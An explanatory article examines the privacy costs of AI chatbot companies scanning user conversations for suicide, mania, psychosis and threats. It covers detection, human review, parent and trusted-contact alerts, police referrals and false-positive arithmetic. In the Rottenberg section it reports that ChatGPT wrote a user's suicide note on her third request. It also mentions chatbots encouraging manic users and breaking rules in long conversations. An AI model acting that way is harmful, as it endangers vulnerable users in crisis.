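# Privacy costs of scanning user conversations to detect mental health crises

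## What is being scanned for, and what is meant by a privacy cost?

Companies that run AI chatbots scan what their users write for signs of a mental health crisis, including talk of suicide or self-harm, symptoms of mania and psychosis, and threats to other people. Software does most of the scanning. Employees read some of the conversations it flags, and in some of those cases the company tells a parent, a friend or the police. The companies want to reach people who are in danger without anyone else knowing. The privacy cost is that other people see what a user wrote in apparent privacy.

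When someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, their messages go to the company's servers, which produce the replies, and the company keeps a copy of the conversation. This written record is the chat log. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* that automated systems and human reviewers can both read the log there.

A crisis signal is any word or pattern in a conversation that someone takes as a sign of one of the states above. A classifier is a program that scores text by how likely it is to belong to a category, such as suicidal intent. A flag is a mark the system puts on a message, a conversation or a whole account when the score passes a level the company has set. Human review means that staff or contractors then read the flagged conversation. An alert is a notice from the company to a parent, a guardian or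 a contact whom the user chose. A referral is the company's own decision to pass a conversation or account details to the police or another state authority without being asked, so disclosure under a warrant is not a referral. Cheon and colleagues distinguish alerts from referrals because an alert mainly leads to care, while a referral can turn a conversation into evidence.

### Sophie Rottenberg

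Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. NPR told her story in August 2026 in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (MPR News, 2026). She had moved in with her parents some months before her death, as her mental health worsened, and they had helped her find a local therapist. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression. She did not tell her parents, her therapist or her best friend how close she was to suicide.

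She did tell ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. She had set the chatbot up as a therapist called Harry, using a prompt shared on Reddit. Her instructions told it to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals, according to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple*. When she wrote about suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT still advised her to see a therapist and gave her the number for the American crisis line, 988. It refused twice to write her suicide note, then wrote it the third time she asked. The log ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Her family learned of it months after her death, when her best friend asked to look at her laptop.

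Laura Reiley does not believe that ChatGPT caused her daughter's death, according to *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026). But she thinks that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have spilled over into relationships with people, and that "she might be alive today."

Nobody can test that, but a parent would understandably want the company to have looked. OpenAI held an explicit record of the danger. If a reviewer had read it in time and been able to telephone the parents, the call would have reached a household where a depression researcher lived and a therapist was already involved. But Rottenberg had hidden her thoughts from these same people. Had she expected OpenAI to call them, she might have written nothing, leaving no record to find. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot missed a chance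 to help when it did not explore why Rottenberg would not talk to her therapist. It could have done so without anyone else reading the conversation.

In May 2026 OpenAI added Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can notify a person the user has named in advance. It would have helped Rottenberg only if she had named someone.

### Suicidal ideation, mania and psychosis

Suicidal ideation is thinking about ending one's own life, and ranges from a passing wish to be dead to a plan with a set date. Mania is a state of elevated mood and energy in which a person sleeps little, acts on impulse and starts ambitious projects without thinking them through. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, in which a person may hear or see things that are not there or hold fixed beliefs that the evidence does not support. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a study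 that tests chatbots on simulated patients, describes psychosis in terms closer to what a chat log might contain: the person finds personal meaning in neutral events, infers threats or hidden intent, and settles on one interpretation when the evidence is unclear.

Rottenberg stated her suicidal thoughts in words that a classifier could catch in a single message. People with mania or psychosis seldom describe their condition so clearly, and they often do not know that they are ill. Of the 185 accounts collected in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), 75 described a loss of insight. Mania is also a change from a person's usual state, which one message cannot show. An excited note about a business plan at four in the morning could come from someone who has not slept for three days or from a night-shift nurse on a break. Delusions are also hard to identify from one message.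 An odd idea about physics becomes worrying when it grows and becomes more fixed over weeks and the person starts to reorganise their life around it.

The logs that researchers have obtained are accordingly very long. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had gone wrong. They produced about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations, or roughly 20,000 messages and 250 conversations per person. Around half of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and around half involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. The median conversation had only 14 messages, so a program that scanned one conversation at a time would usually have processed only a small part of a person's log. Where the 185 accounts gave a duration for the symptoms, the median was four months. Neither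 collection is a random sample of users, and milder or shorter episodes may well look different.

This matters for privacy because a system can notice a slow change only by connecting what a person writes today with what they wrote last month. OpenAI already does a version of this for suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI explains that a request can look harmless until it is read alongside an earlier conversation. A specially trained model therefore writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which the company keeps for a limited time. This work does not yet extend to mania or psychosis. If it did, the notes would presumably have to draw on a lot of ordinary talk about sleep, money, work and ideas, because the symptoms show there.

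### How many people are involved

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania.

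To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what a worrying conversation looks like. Outside clinicians checked the definitions. The company then estimated how much of its live traffic fitted them. It did not publish the sample size or the detection's error rate, and it called the result an "initial analysis" that might change materially. It warned that small differences in method can change the figures a lot because the events are so rare. Some users also fall into more than one category, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

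The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* estimated that, of 800 million weekly users, 1.2 million (0.15%) showed signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. NPR, using a later figure of 900 million users, put the first group at 1.35 million. The increase reflects growth in ChatGPT's audience, not a new measurement of distress. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, was among the studies still using the 0.15% estimate in November 2026.

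None of this gives the base rate, the share of users who are actually in crisis. OpenAI counted users whose messages appeared to show a crisis. That count excludes suicidal users whose messages show no sign of it, and it may include users who aren't in crisis.

A newer, independent estimate varies 23-fold depending on the definition used. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. They found 1,317 conversations (0.21%) in which an identifiable real person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem, and 30,394 (4.90%) that touched on mental health at all. These figures cannot confirm or refute OpenAI's, because they count conversations rather than users and most talk about mental health is not a crisis. People may also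 confide less in conversations that end up in a public dataset. A company that scans its users' conversations also has to choose a definition, and that choice determines how many users' conversations a reviewer might read.

### Privacy as a matter of where information goes

It is not obvious what counts as a loss of privacy here. One account is contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in 2004 and 2010. On this theory, people always share information in some setting, and each setting has norms about where the information may go next. A flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a doctor may describe a patient's depression to a specialist but would violate the patient's privacy by saying the same words to the patient's employer. This account works better than defining privacy as secrecy, which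 would mean that Rottenberg gave up her privacy when she typed the first message to a company's server. That definition seems wrong because people tell secrets to doctors all the time and do not think they have thereby told everyone.

Any such flow has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition under which it moves, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal order. If any of these changes, the result is a different flow that needs its own justification.

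Suppose a user writes, "I don't think I'll be here at Christmas." Cheon and colleagues divide the route from a chatbot to the police into stages, and the message would pass through them like this:

| Stage | Sender | Recipient | Type of information | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The user | The model, which the company runs | A thought or feeling | To get a reply |
| Detection | The company | A classifier | The same words | To look for risk |
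| Review | The company | Staff or contractors | The conversation and its flag | To decide whether to act |
| Referral | The company | The police | Some or all of the conversation, with account details | The company's own criteria, within what the law permits |

The user is the subject of the information in every row but the sender only in the first. In the later rows the company sends it, usually without the user's knowledge. Cheon and colleagues compare each stage with the original conversation as well as with the stage before it, because small changes can add up to a large one. They add a last stage, in which the police pass the record to prosecutors and courts and the purpose shifts from preventing harm to punishing it. They also note that the people a user writes about become subjects. For example, someone who asks a chatbot how to help a suicidal brother puts the brother's state of mind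 into the log without his consent.

An alert sends information to a different recipient, and the amount it discloses is a poor measure of the harm. OpenAI's notice to a trusted contact gives only the general reason, that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and includes no chat details or transcript. Rottenberg might have minded her parents receiving one such sentence more than a stranger reading all 1,800 pages.

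The theory is weak here because it relies on settled norms, and conversations with chatbots are too new to have many, as Cheon and colleagues admit. They start from the principle that a company may use a conversation only to produce replies and must justify any other use, and they call this a normative choice rather than something they observed among users. A reader who thinks of ChatGPT as something like a social network, where companies routinely monitor posts, would find the detection stage unremarkable. The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, because Cheon and colleagues accept detection and review as long as the company discloses their scope and standards, and they keep their strictest conditions for information flows to the state.

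### The costs

A privacy cost is what people lose when their words leave the setting in which they wrote them. The most obvious is that a stranger reads them. A woman who read users' conversations at OpenAI "used to feel like she read people's diaries for a living", according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. This is an intrusion even if nothing further happens and the user never learns of it.

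A flag also labels the user as possibly being in crisis. Someone who writes that they won't be here at Christmas may be about to kill themselves, or may be travelling. If the flag is wrong, the company now holds a false statement about that person's mental state. A correct flag gives the company inferred health data (conclusions about someone's health drawn from other data) that the person may never have shared with anyone.

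Reporting can do more visible harm. An alert may go to a parent who is contributing to the problem, and a referral may send armed police to someone who needed medical care. Cheon and colleagues cite the scholar Mason Marks's 2019 warning that automated suicide detection on social media can lead to confrontations with the police and unnecessary involuntary hospitalisation. Storage prolongs the risk, since the conversation and the flag can outlast the crisis and appear in court later.

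Scanning can also make people hold back, even if no classifier ever flags them. Someone who suspects that the company is reading may soften what they write, or write nothing. That person loses a place to speak, and the company loses the crisis signal it was scanning for, which reduces the benefit that is supposed to justify the other privacy costs.

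## How does a private message come to be read by someone else?

Suppose again that a ChatGPT user writes, "I don't think I'll be here at Christmas." Several pieces of software process the message before any person could read it, and in most cases nobody ever does. If someone at OpenAI does read it, the next step depends mainly on whether the user or somebody else seems to be in danger. OpenAI's own descriptions of the process, posted since August 2025, leave gaps but are detailed enough to follow a message through it.

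### The reply

The first responses to a message about suicide or self-harm are automated and don't require anyone at the company to read the conversation. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to acknowledge the person's feelings instead. When someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT refers them to a crisis line (988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain) or, in other countries, to an online directory of helplines. Classifiers also check the chatbot's answers and block those that break safety rules, with stronger protections for minors and for people who have not logged in.

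Showing a crisis line in the chat takes away almost none of the user's privacy, but the user still has to make the call. Google is relying on such referrals in a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, who had confided in its chatbot, Gemini. According to Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*, Google told the court that Gemini had referred him to a crisis line several times, including in one of their last exchanges. His father found his body several days later.

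ChatGPT's replies also become less reliable as a conversation grows. OpenAI acknowledged in the same 2025 post that ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. It might also respond badly to signs of mania. In OpenAI's example, someone who hasn't slept for two nights says they have realised they are invincible and can drive around the clock, and ChatGPT might treat this as play and encourage it. OpenAI was working on an update that would make ChatGPT explain the danger and suggest rest, which again would need no human reader.

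### The flag

Monitoring systems analyse the same message separately from the reply. OpenAI listed some of its systems in *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026). They include classifiers; reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering; hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files; and blocklists of entries the company has decided to stop. The systems analyse both what a person writes and how they use the account, and can flag a single conversation or the whole account.

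Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a similar arrangement. It can run several classifiers at once, each designed to detect one type of harm, while the conversation continues normally. It also takes action against whole accounts. A separate protocol covers users who express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm.

In 2025 OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. Those thresholds applied to the chatbot's answers, but flagging a conversation for human review also depends on a threshold. Lowering it catches more people in danger but also sends reviewers more conversations from people who are fine. How many more depends on the classifier's error rate.

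### Notes from earlier conversations

The remark about Christmas is ambiguous alone, but it would be much less so if the same user had written last week about giving away their belongings. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to connect messages like these. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to write a summary, how much of the earlier conversation might matter and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

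OpenAI tested the notes and the related training on conversations written to imitate high-risk situations. Within one long conversation, safe replies improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. The company did not publish the starting rates, so readers cannot tell from these figures how often ChatGPT still answers badly. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

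OpenAI also graded the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more for privacy, because a mistaken note about someone's state of mind can affect how the chatbot responds to them in later conversations. OpenAI's description doesn't mention a way for users to read or correct the notes.

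It describes the notes as an aid to the model and does not explain whether staff can also open them. Staff do have another way to look into a user's past.

### Human review

Once the systems have flagged a conversation or an account, trained reviewers assess it. According to the April 2026 post, they consider the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time." OpenAI's reason is that automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without capturing what the person meant. This is sensible, but reading more context also increases the loss of privacy. To learn that a worrying message was only about a holiday, a reviewer may have to read about the user's marriage, job and health. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and requires them to work in secure systems and maintain confidentiality.

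The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, decide that the user has broken the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. OpenAI reserves deeper investigation for a small subset of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. Staff then rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. More people can therefore learn about a conversation at each stage, even if it never leaves the company's control.

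OpenAI usually bans users for serious violations. It may also disable their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal, and staff then review the decision, which presumably means looking at the conversation again.

The order of events can differ from this outline. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers a lawsuit by a woman, suing as Jane Doe, whose stalker used ChatGPT. She alleges that OpenAI flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account, and that a human team reviewed it only the next day. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats that named particular targets. According to the suit, OpenAI knew he was dangerous but neither suspended his access nor warned the people he had named. If these allegations are true, reviewers read the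 worst of his chats without protecting anyone.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically, without a human reading it, when there are signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously hurting another person (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). If ChatGPT ends several chats for this reason, the company may pause the account. This exposes less than human review does, but no person checks whether the software was right, and it cuts off someone who may have been using the chatbot to calm themselves down.

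It is harder to establish who reads a suicidal adult's messages. In August 2025 OpenAI described human review only for users who were planning to harm others. Its April 2026 description covers any account or conversation flagged for possible rule-breaking or harmful activity, and the company separately promises human review before it notifies a parent or a chosen contact. These statements don't establish whether a person reads the Christmas message if its author is an adult who has named no contact. If someone does, a stranger reads that user's thoughts and nobody outside the company will hear about it.

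### Who can be told

Information can leave OpenAI in three ways at this point. The company described them in April and May 2026 as follows:

| | Notice to a parent | Notice to a trusted contact | Referral to the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose messages can lead to it | A teenager whose account is linked to a parent's | An adult who has switched the feature on | Any user |
| Danger | Possible acute distress | A serious self-harm concern | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
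| Who chose the recipient | The family, by linking accounts | The user | OpenAI |
| What the recipient learns | Only what is needed to support the teenager's safety | That self-harm came up in a worrying way | Not specified |

### Notices to parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can change the teenager's settings but cannot read the conversations. In rare cases, when both the software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parents by email, text message, push notification or all three.

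OpenAI's parent notifications began as a way to reach a distressed child's family, but since July 2026 the company has also notified linked parents when it deactivates their child's account over violence. Constantin reported that it was working on a similar notice for paused accounts. Some of these punished accounts will belong to children in distress, since a teenager who writes obsessively about hurting classmates may also be in a crisis.

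OpenAI also has to estimate every user's age, including adults', to work out who is a teenager. Its software automatically places anyone it estimates to be under 18 in a restricted version of the chatbot, which launched in August 2026 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). The estimate draws on signals such as how the person behaves, and the software keeps checking for new signals. An adult whom it misjudges can confirm their age through a second company, Persona. Placing someone in the teen version does not give OpenAI a parent to contact, because notices to parents depend on linked accounts.

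### Trusted Contact

Adults had no equivalent until 7 May 2026, when OpenAI began rolling out the feature described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user opts in and names one person aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea). That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline, the user can ask someone else. Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement at any time.

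If the monitoring systems later detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify their contact. It encourages the user to reach out to the contact themselves and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case. The contact gets a brief message only if the reviewers agree that the case may be serious. The message encourages the contact to check in and links to expert advice on how to talk about suicide.

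A notice to someone the user chose in advance changes much less about where they expected their words to go than a notice to a parent or the police. The user is also warned before any notice is sent, so they can speak to that person first, in their own words. But the warning comes before the human review, so a user whose remark the software misread will still learn, in the middle of a private conversation, that staff are about to look at it. They may write more carefully from then on.

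OpenAI says it tries to complete these reviews in under an hour, but it published no figures on how often it does. That would be fast enough for a friend to call the same evening, but possibly too slow for someone who has already started to act. OpenAI also concedes that a notice may not always reflect exactly what the person is going through.

The biggest limitation is that people must enrol before they need help. A person who hides suicidal thoughts from everyone they know, as Rottenberg did, has an obvious reason not to enrol. Those who do are probably more willing than average to accept help, and a crisis line or a nudge to ring a friend might have been enough for them.

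### Does OpenAI report suicidal users to the police?

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", out of respect for the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. If it still follows this rule, the person who wrote the Christmas message should not get a police visit because of what they typed.

OpenAI seems to have made an exception for teenagers almost immediately. When it launched parental controls that September, it said it might contact the police if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. This brief secondhand account leaves unclear how hard the company would try to reach a parent first.

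For adults, OpenAI's April 2026 post neither repeats nor withdraws the 2025 statement. It mentions police referrals only in connection with harm to others. For self-harm, it describes crisis resources, encouragement to seek out professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, advice to get emergency help. Trusted Contact, launched nine days later, alerts a friend rather than the authorities. The rule for adults therefore probably still stands as a practice, but it would be unwise to treat it as a promise, because the 2025 statement said "currently" and OpenAI has not addressed it since.

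The rule also offers little protection to a suicidal person who talks of harming someone else. A man who writes that he will kill his wife and then himself has described harm to another person, and OpenAI has loosened its criteria for referring such cases. In 2025 it wrote that it "may" refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026 it had dropped the "may" and said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. It added that its criteria are flexible because a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack.

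A rule that required all three details (target, means and timing) would miss many people who plan violence. But those details also distinguish a plan from an outburst of anger. Without them, a reviewer must rely more on tone and the user's history, and so must read more of the log and guess more about what it means.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI published its first figure for the third quarter of 2026 on 30 October, in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) quotes the central claim, that OpenAI "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026", which averages a little more than two a day. The article also notes that the post gives no breakdown.

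Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies involved, separate threats against particular people from broader plots, or give the number of arrests and charges. Rijo also notes that there is no earlier quarter to compare with and no count of the conversations that reviewers read to arrive at 200 referrals. That count would matter most for privacy, because reviewers who read 400 conversations to make 200 referrals would see far fewer private messages than reviewers who read 400,000.

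The figure does fit the view that OpenAI rarely sends suicidal adults to the police. Even if every referral had concerned suicide, the referrals would have covered very few of the million or more users a week whose messages suggest suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One concerned a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other was about a farmer, aged 36, from Espírito Santo in Brazil. He allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who argues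 that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, not ChatGPT's answers.

If the lawyer is right, that is a serious defect in the referral, because a reader cannot tell from half of a conversation whether the chatbot was playing along with a story, urging him on or trying to calm him. Sending less text normally protects a user's privacy, but here it may have removed context he needed for his defence.

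The OECD's database of AI incidents includes another case, *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), in which a man repeatedly described plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. According to the entry's AI-written summary, OpenAI's automated system both detected the threat and reported it to the FBI. The summary probably skips a step, since OpenAI says human reviewers check flagged conversations before any are referred to the police.

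Authorities also request data from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In the previous half-year, OpenAI received 75 requests for content, 224 for other data and 10 emergency requests, and it disclosed data in response to only one of the emergency requests. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI contacted the authorities on its own initiative more often than governments had requested content in the first half of the year.

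OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, with new editions every six months. The report will include anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically.

### The diary in Florida

A case involving Claude shows each step from a message to an arrest. *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police* (Constantin, 2026) and *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026) relay the arrest report's details of the messages and the review. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a woman allegedly wrote to Claude that she was going to shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office. At 1:07 a.m. the next day, she allegedly wrote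 that this was the last chance, she was done and she had got a new gun.

Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. A woman's statements were severe enough to go to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained her at her home without incident.

The sheriff, Carmine Marceno, told the local station WINK News that the woman later said she uses AI like a "diary". Court records list a charge, filed on 30 September, under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. The offense is a second-degree felony, as Wilkins (2026) also reported in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, with a maximum penalty of 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November. Anthropic had made no public comment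 by early October. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, counted her conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach the police since August.

A reviewer would understandably act on those two messages, because someone had named a target and then mentioned a new weapon. If a shooting had followed, the company would have had no good explanation for staying silent. But the public has only two messages, which investigators selected from what Dellinger describes as an ongoing conversation. Readers can't tell from them whether the first message would have been enough on its own, or what she and Claude had discussed before it. "Key phrases" is also the investigators' term, and may be a simplification of Anthropic's classifiers.

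Her explanation matters even if every word in the report is accurate. People write things in diaries that they would never say to the person concerned, and a diary is useful partly because nobody else reads it. If she thought of Claude as a diary, she was not trying to frighten the sheriff's office, which learned of the threat only because Anthropic passed it on. She could still have been dangerous, since people also write down real plans. But the referral turned a private statement into the main evidence for a charge of making a threat.

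Two of Anthropic's policies give it room to do this, and its privacy policy fits this case better. The version in force since 10 September lets Anthropic share personal data with law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, had already criticized an earlier version, effective from 8 July, for letting the company's good faith take the place of a warrant. Dellinger took the basis for the report to be Anthropic's policy on government requests, which makes an exception to the company's usual demand for legal process when an emergency may lead to imminent physical harm or death. But that policy governs how Anthropic answers the authorities, and in this case the company approached them.

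"Any person" includes the user, so the clause would allow Anthropic to send the police a conversation in which someone threatens only themselves. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring such cases to the police.

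## How often is a flag wrong?

Crises are rare among a chatbot's users, so even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Each wrong flag may lead a stranger to read the private conversation of someone who isn't in crisis.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Sensitivity is the share of people in crisis whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people not in crisis whom it leaves alone. Together with the base rate, they determine the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who really are in crisis:

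PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1.8 million people, are suicidal. This treats OpenAI's estimate of worrying conversations as a true base rate. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 1.62 million of these people and misses 180,000. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of everyone else, or about 12 million people, so only about 12% of its flags are correct. The table adds a stricter classifier and a state that affects only 1 user in 100,000.

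| Base rate | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 99% | 1.62 million | 12 million | 12% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 1.62 million | 1.2 million | 57% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10,800 | 12 million | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 10,800 | 1.2 million | 0.9% |

OpenAI wrote in a footnote to its October 2025 figures that "we have to tolerate some false positives" to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

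If a person reads every flagged chat, each false flag exposes the chat of someone who was never in danger. At five minutes per flag, reviewing the flags in the first row of the table would take about 28,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's small team of Trusted Contact reviewers presumably sees only a tiny fraction of what a classifier like this would flag.

The example also counts each user once a week, whereas software often scores each message separately. If someone sends 50 harmless messages in a week and the software wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, that person has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag. This assumes that errors are random. In practice, the software probably wrongly flags the same people repeatedly, such as those who joke about death or write crime novels.

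### Tests on suicidal language

*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) tested two detectors on what teenagers typed into messages, searches and other apps. Trained raters labelled 171,468 entries from 22 teenagers at elevated risk and judged 749 of them (0.44%) to be about suicide. One detector was a list of suicide-related words and phrases that the researchers had adapted to teenage slang, and the other was GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose OpenAI model. Both found 86% of the suicide-related entries and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the others. But because so few entries were about suicide, only 57% of the word list's flags were right, and only 36% of GPT-4o mini's.

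"Right" here meant only that the entry was about suicide. Staff also read all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged in one group of teenagers, and found that 53% concerned suicide. Of those, an estimated 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms" (short for "kill myself"). Others were pleas to a friend to stay alive, song lyrics or remarks about Romeo. Only 14.5% of the entries about suicide seriously expressed the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Multiplying the two shares suggests that about 8% of the flagged entries were what a crisis team would be looking for, even though the researchers had recruited these teenagers because many of them were at risk.

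A second filter should help a great deal, because real crises are much more common among the flags it checks. If a second classifier, also with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, checked the 13.6 million flags in the first row of the table, about 92% of the flags it kept would be right. But that calculation assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, and both may well flag the same joke. When Bloom and colleagues had GPT-4o mini pick out the serious, current, first-person entries from the word list's flags, 34% of its choices were right, which is much better than 8% but far below 92%. It also missed 35% of the genuine entries.

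Newer models, or models trained for this task, might do better, but no model can tell what "kms" means when it is the whole entry. The researchers had only what each teenager typed, without the replies. A chatbot company has both sides of the conversation and often months of history, so it can more often tell what such a message means.

### What companies have published

OpenAI's best-known scores measure how well its chatbot replies, not how accurately its monitoring system flags users. The company reported that GPT-5 complied with its standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and in 92% of those about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. A reply can be kind and sensible even if a separate monitoring system has misjudged the user. Clinicians who graded replies for the company agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so the human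 standard is also somewhat uncertain.

Slingshot AI has disclosed more about Ash, its chatbot for mental health support. A fast classifier flags conversations broadly, and a slower language model checks the results. When both find a risk of suicide or self-harm, Ash shows a banner with crisis resources. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to research use. Most of the authors work for Slingshot. The researchers ran a separate language model, the judge, over every conversation four times, and psychologists read the conversations that the judge had flagged and Ash's classifier had not.

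The psychologists found 80 conversations with a genuine risk that the classifier had missed. The judge and the classifier had both flagged another 456. If all of those were genuine, the classifier caught about 85% of the genuine cases that the judge found. Ash, which works separately from the classifier, had still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. These results are encouraging, but nobody read the conversations that neither the judge nor the classifier flagged, so the true number of misses could be higher.

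The judge also produced many false positives. In the first 10,000 conversations, one positive result in four runs was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists, who found no risk in 231 of the 276 they read. For the second 10,000, the researchers required three positive results out of four, and the psychologists found no risk in 33 of the 68 they read. The stricter rule meant that fewer people had their conversations read unnecessarily, but it may also have missed some genuine cases. The audit does not show how often the classifier's own flags were wrong, because the psychologists did not read those conversations.

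### People who do not say it outright

Passive ideation is the clinical term for a wish to be dead without a plan or intention to act. People often express it indirectly, in remarks that don't mention death, such as "I don't think I'll be here at Christmas." *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) lists feeling like a burden and feeling cut off from other people among the signs that are harder to detect than an explicit statement. Plenty of people feel this way without being suicidal, so a system that flagged every such remark would miss fewer people in danger but would also flag many who were only lonely.

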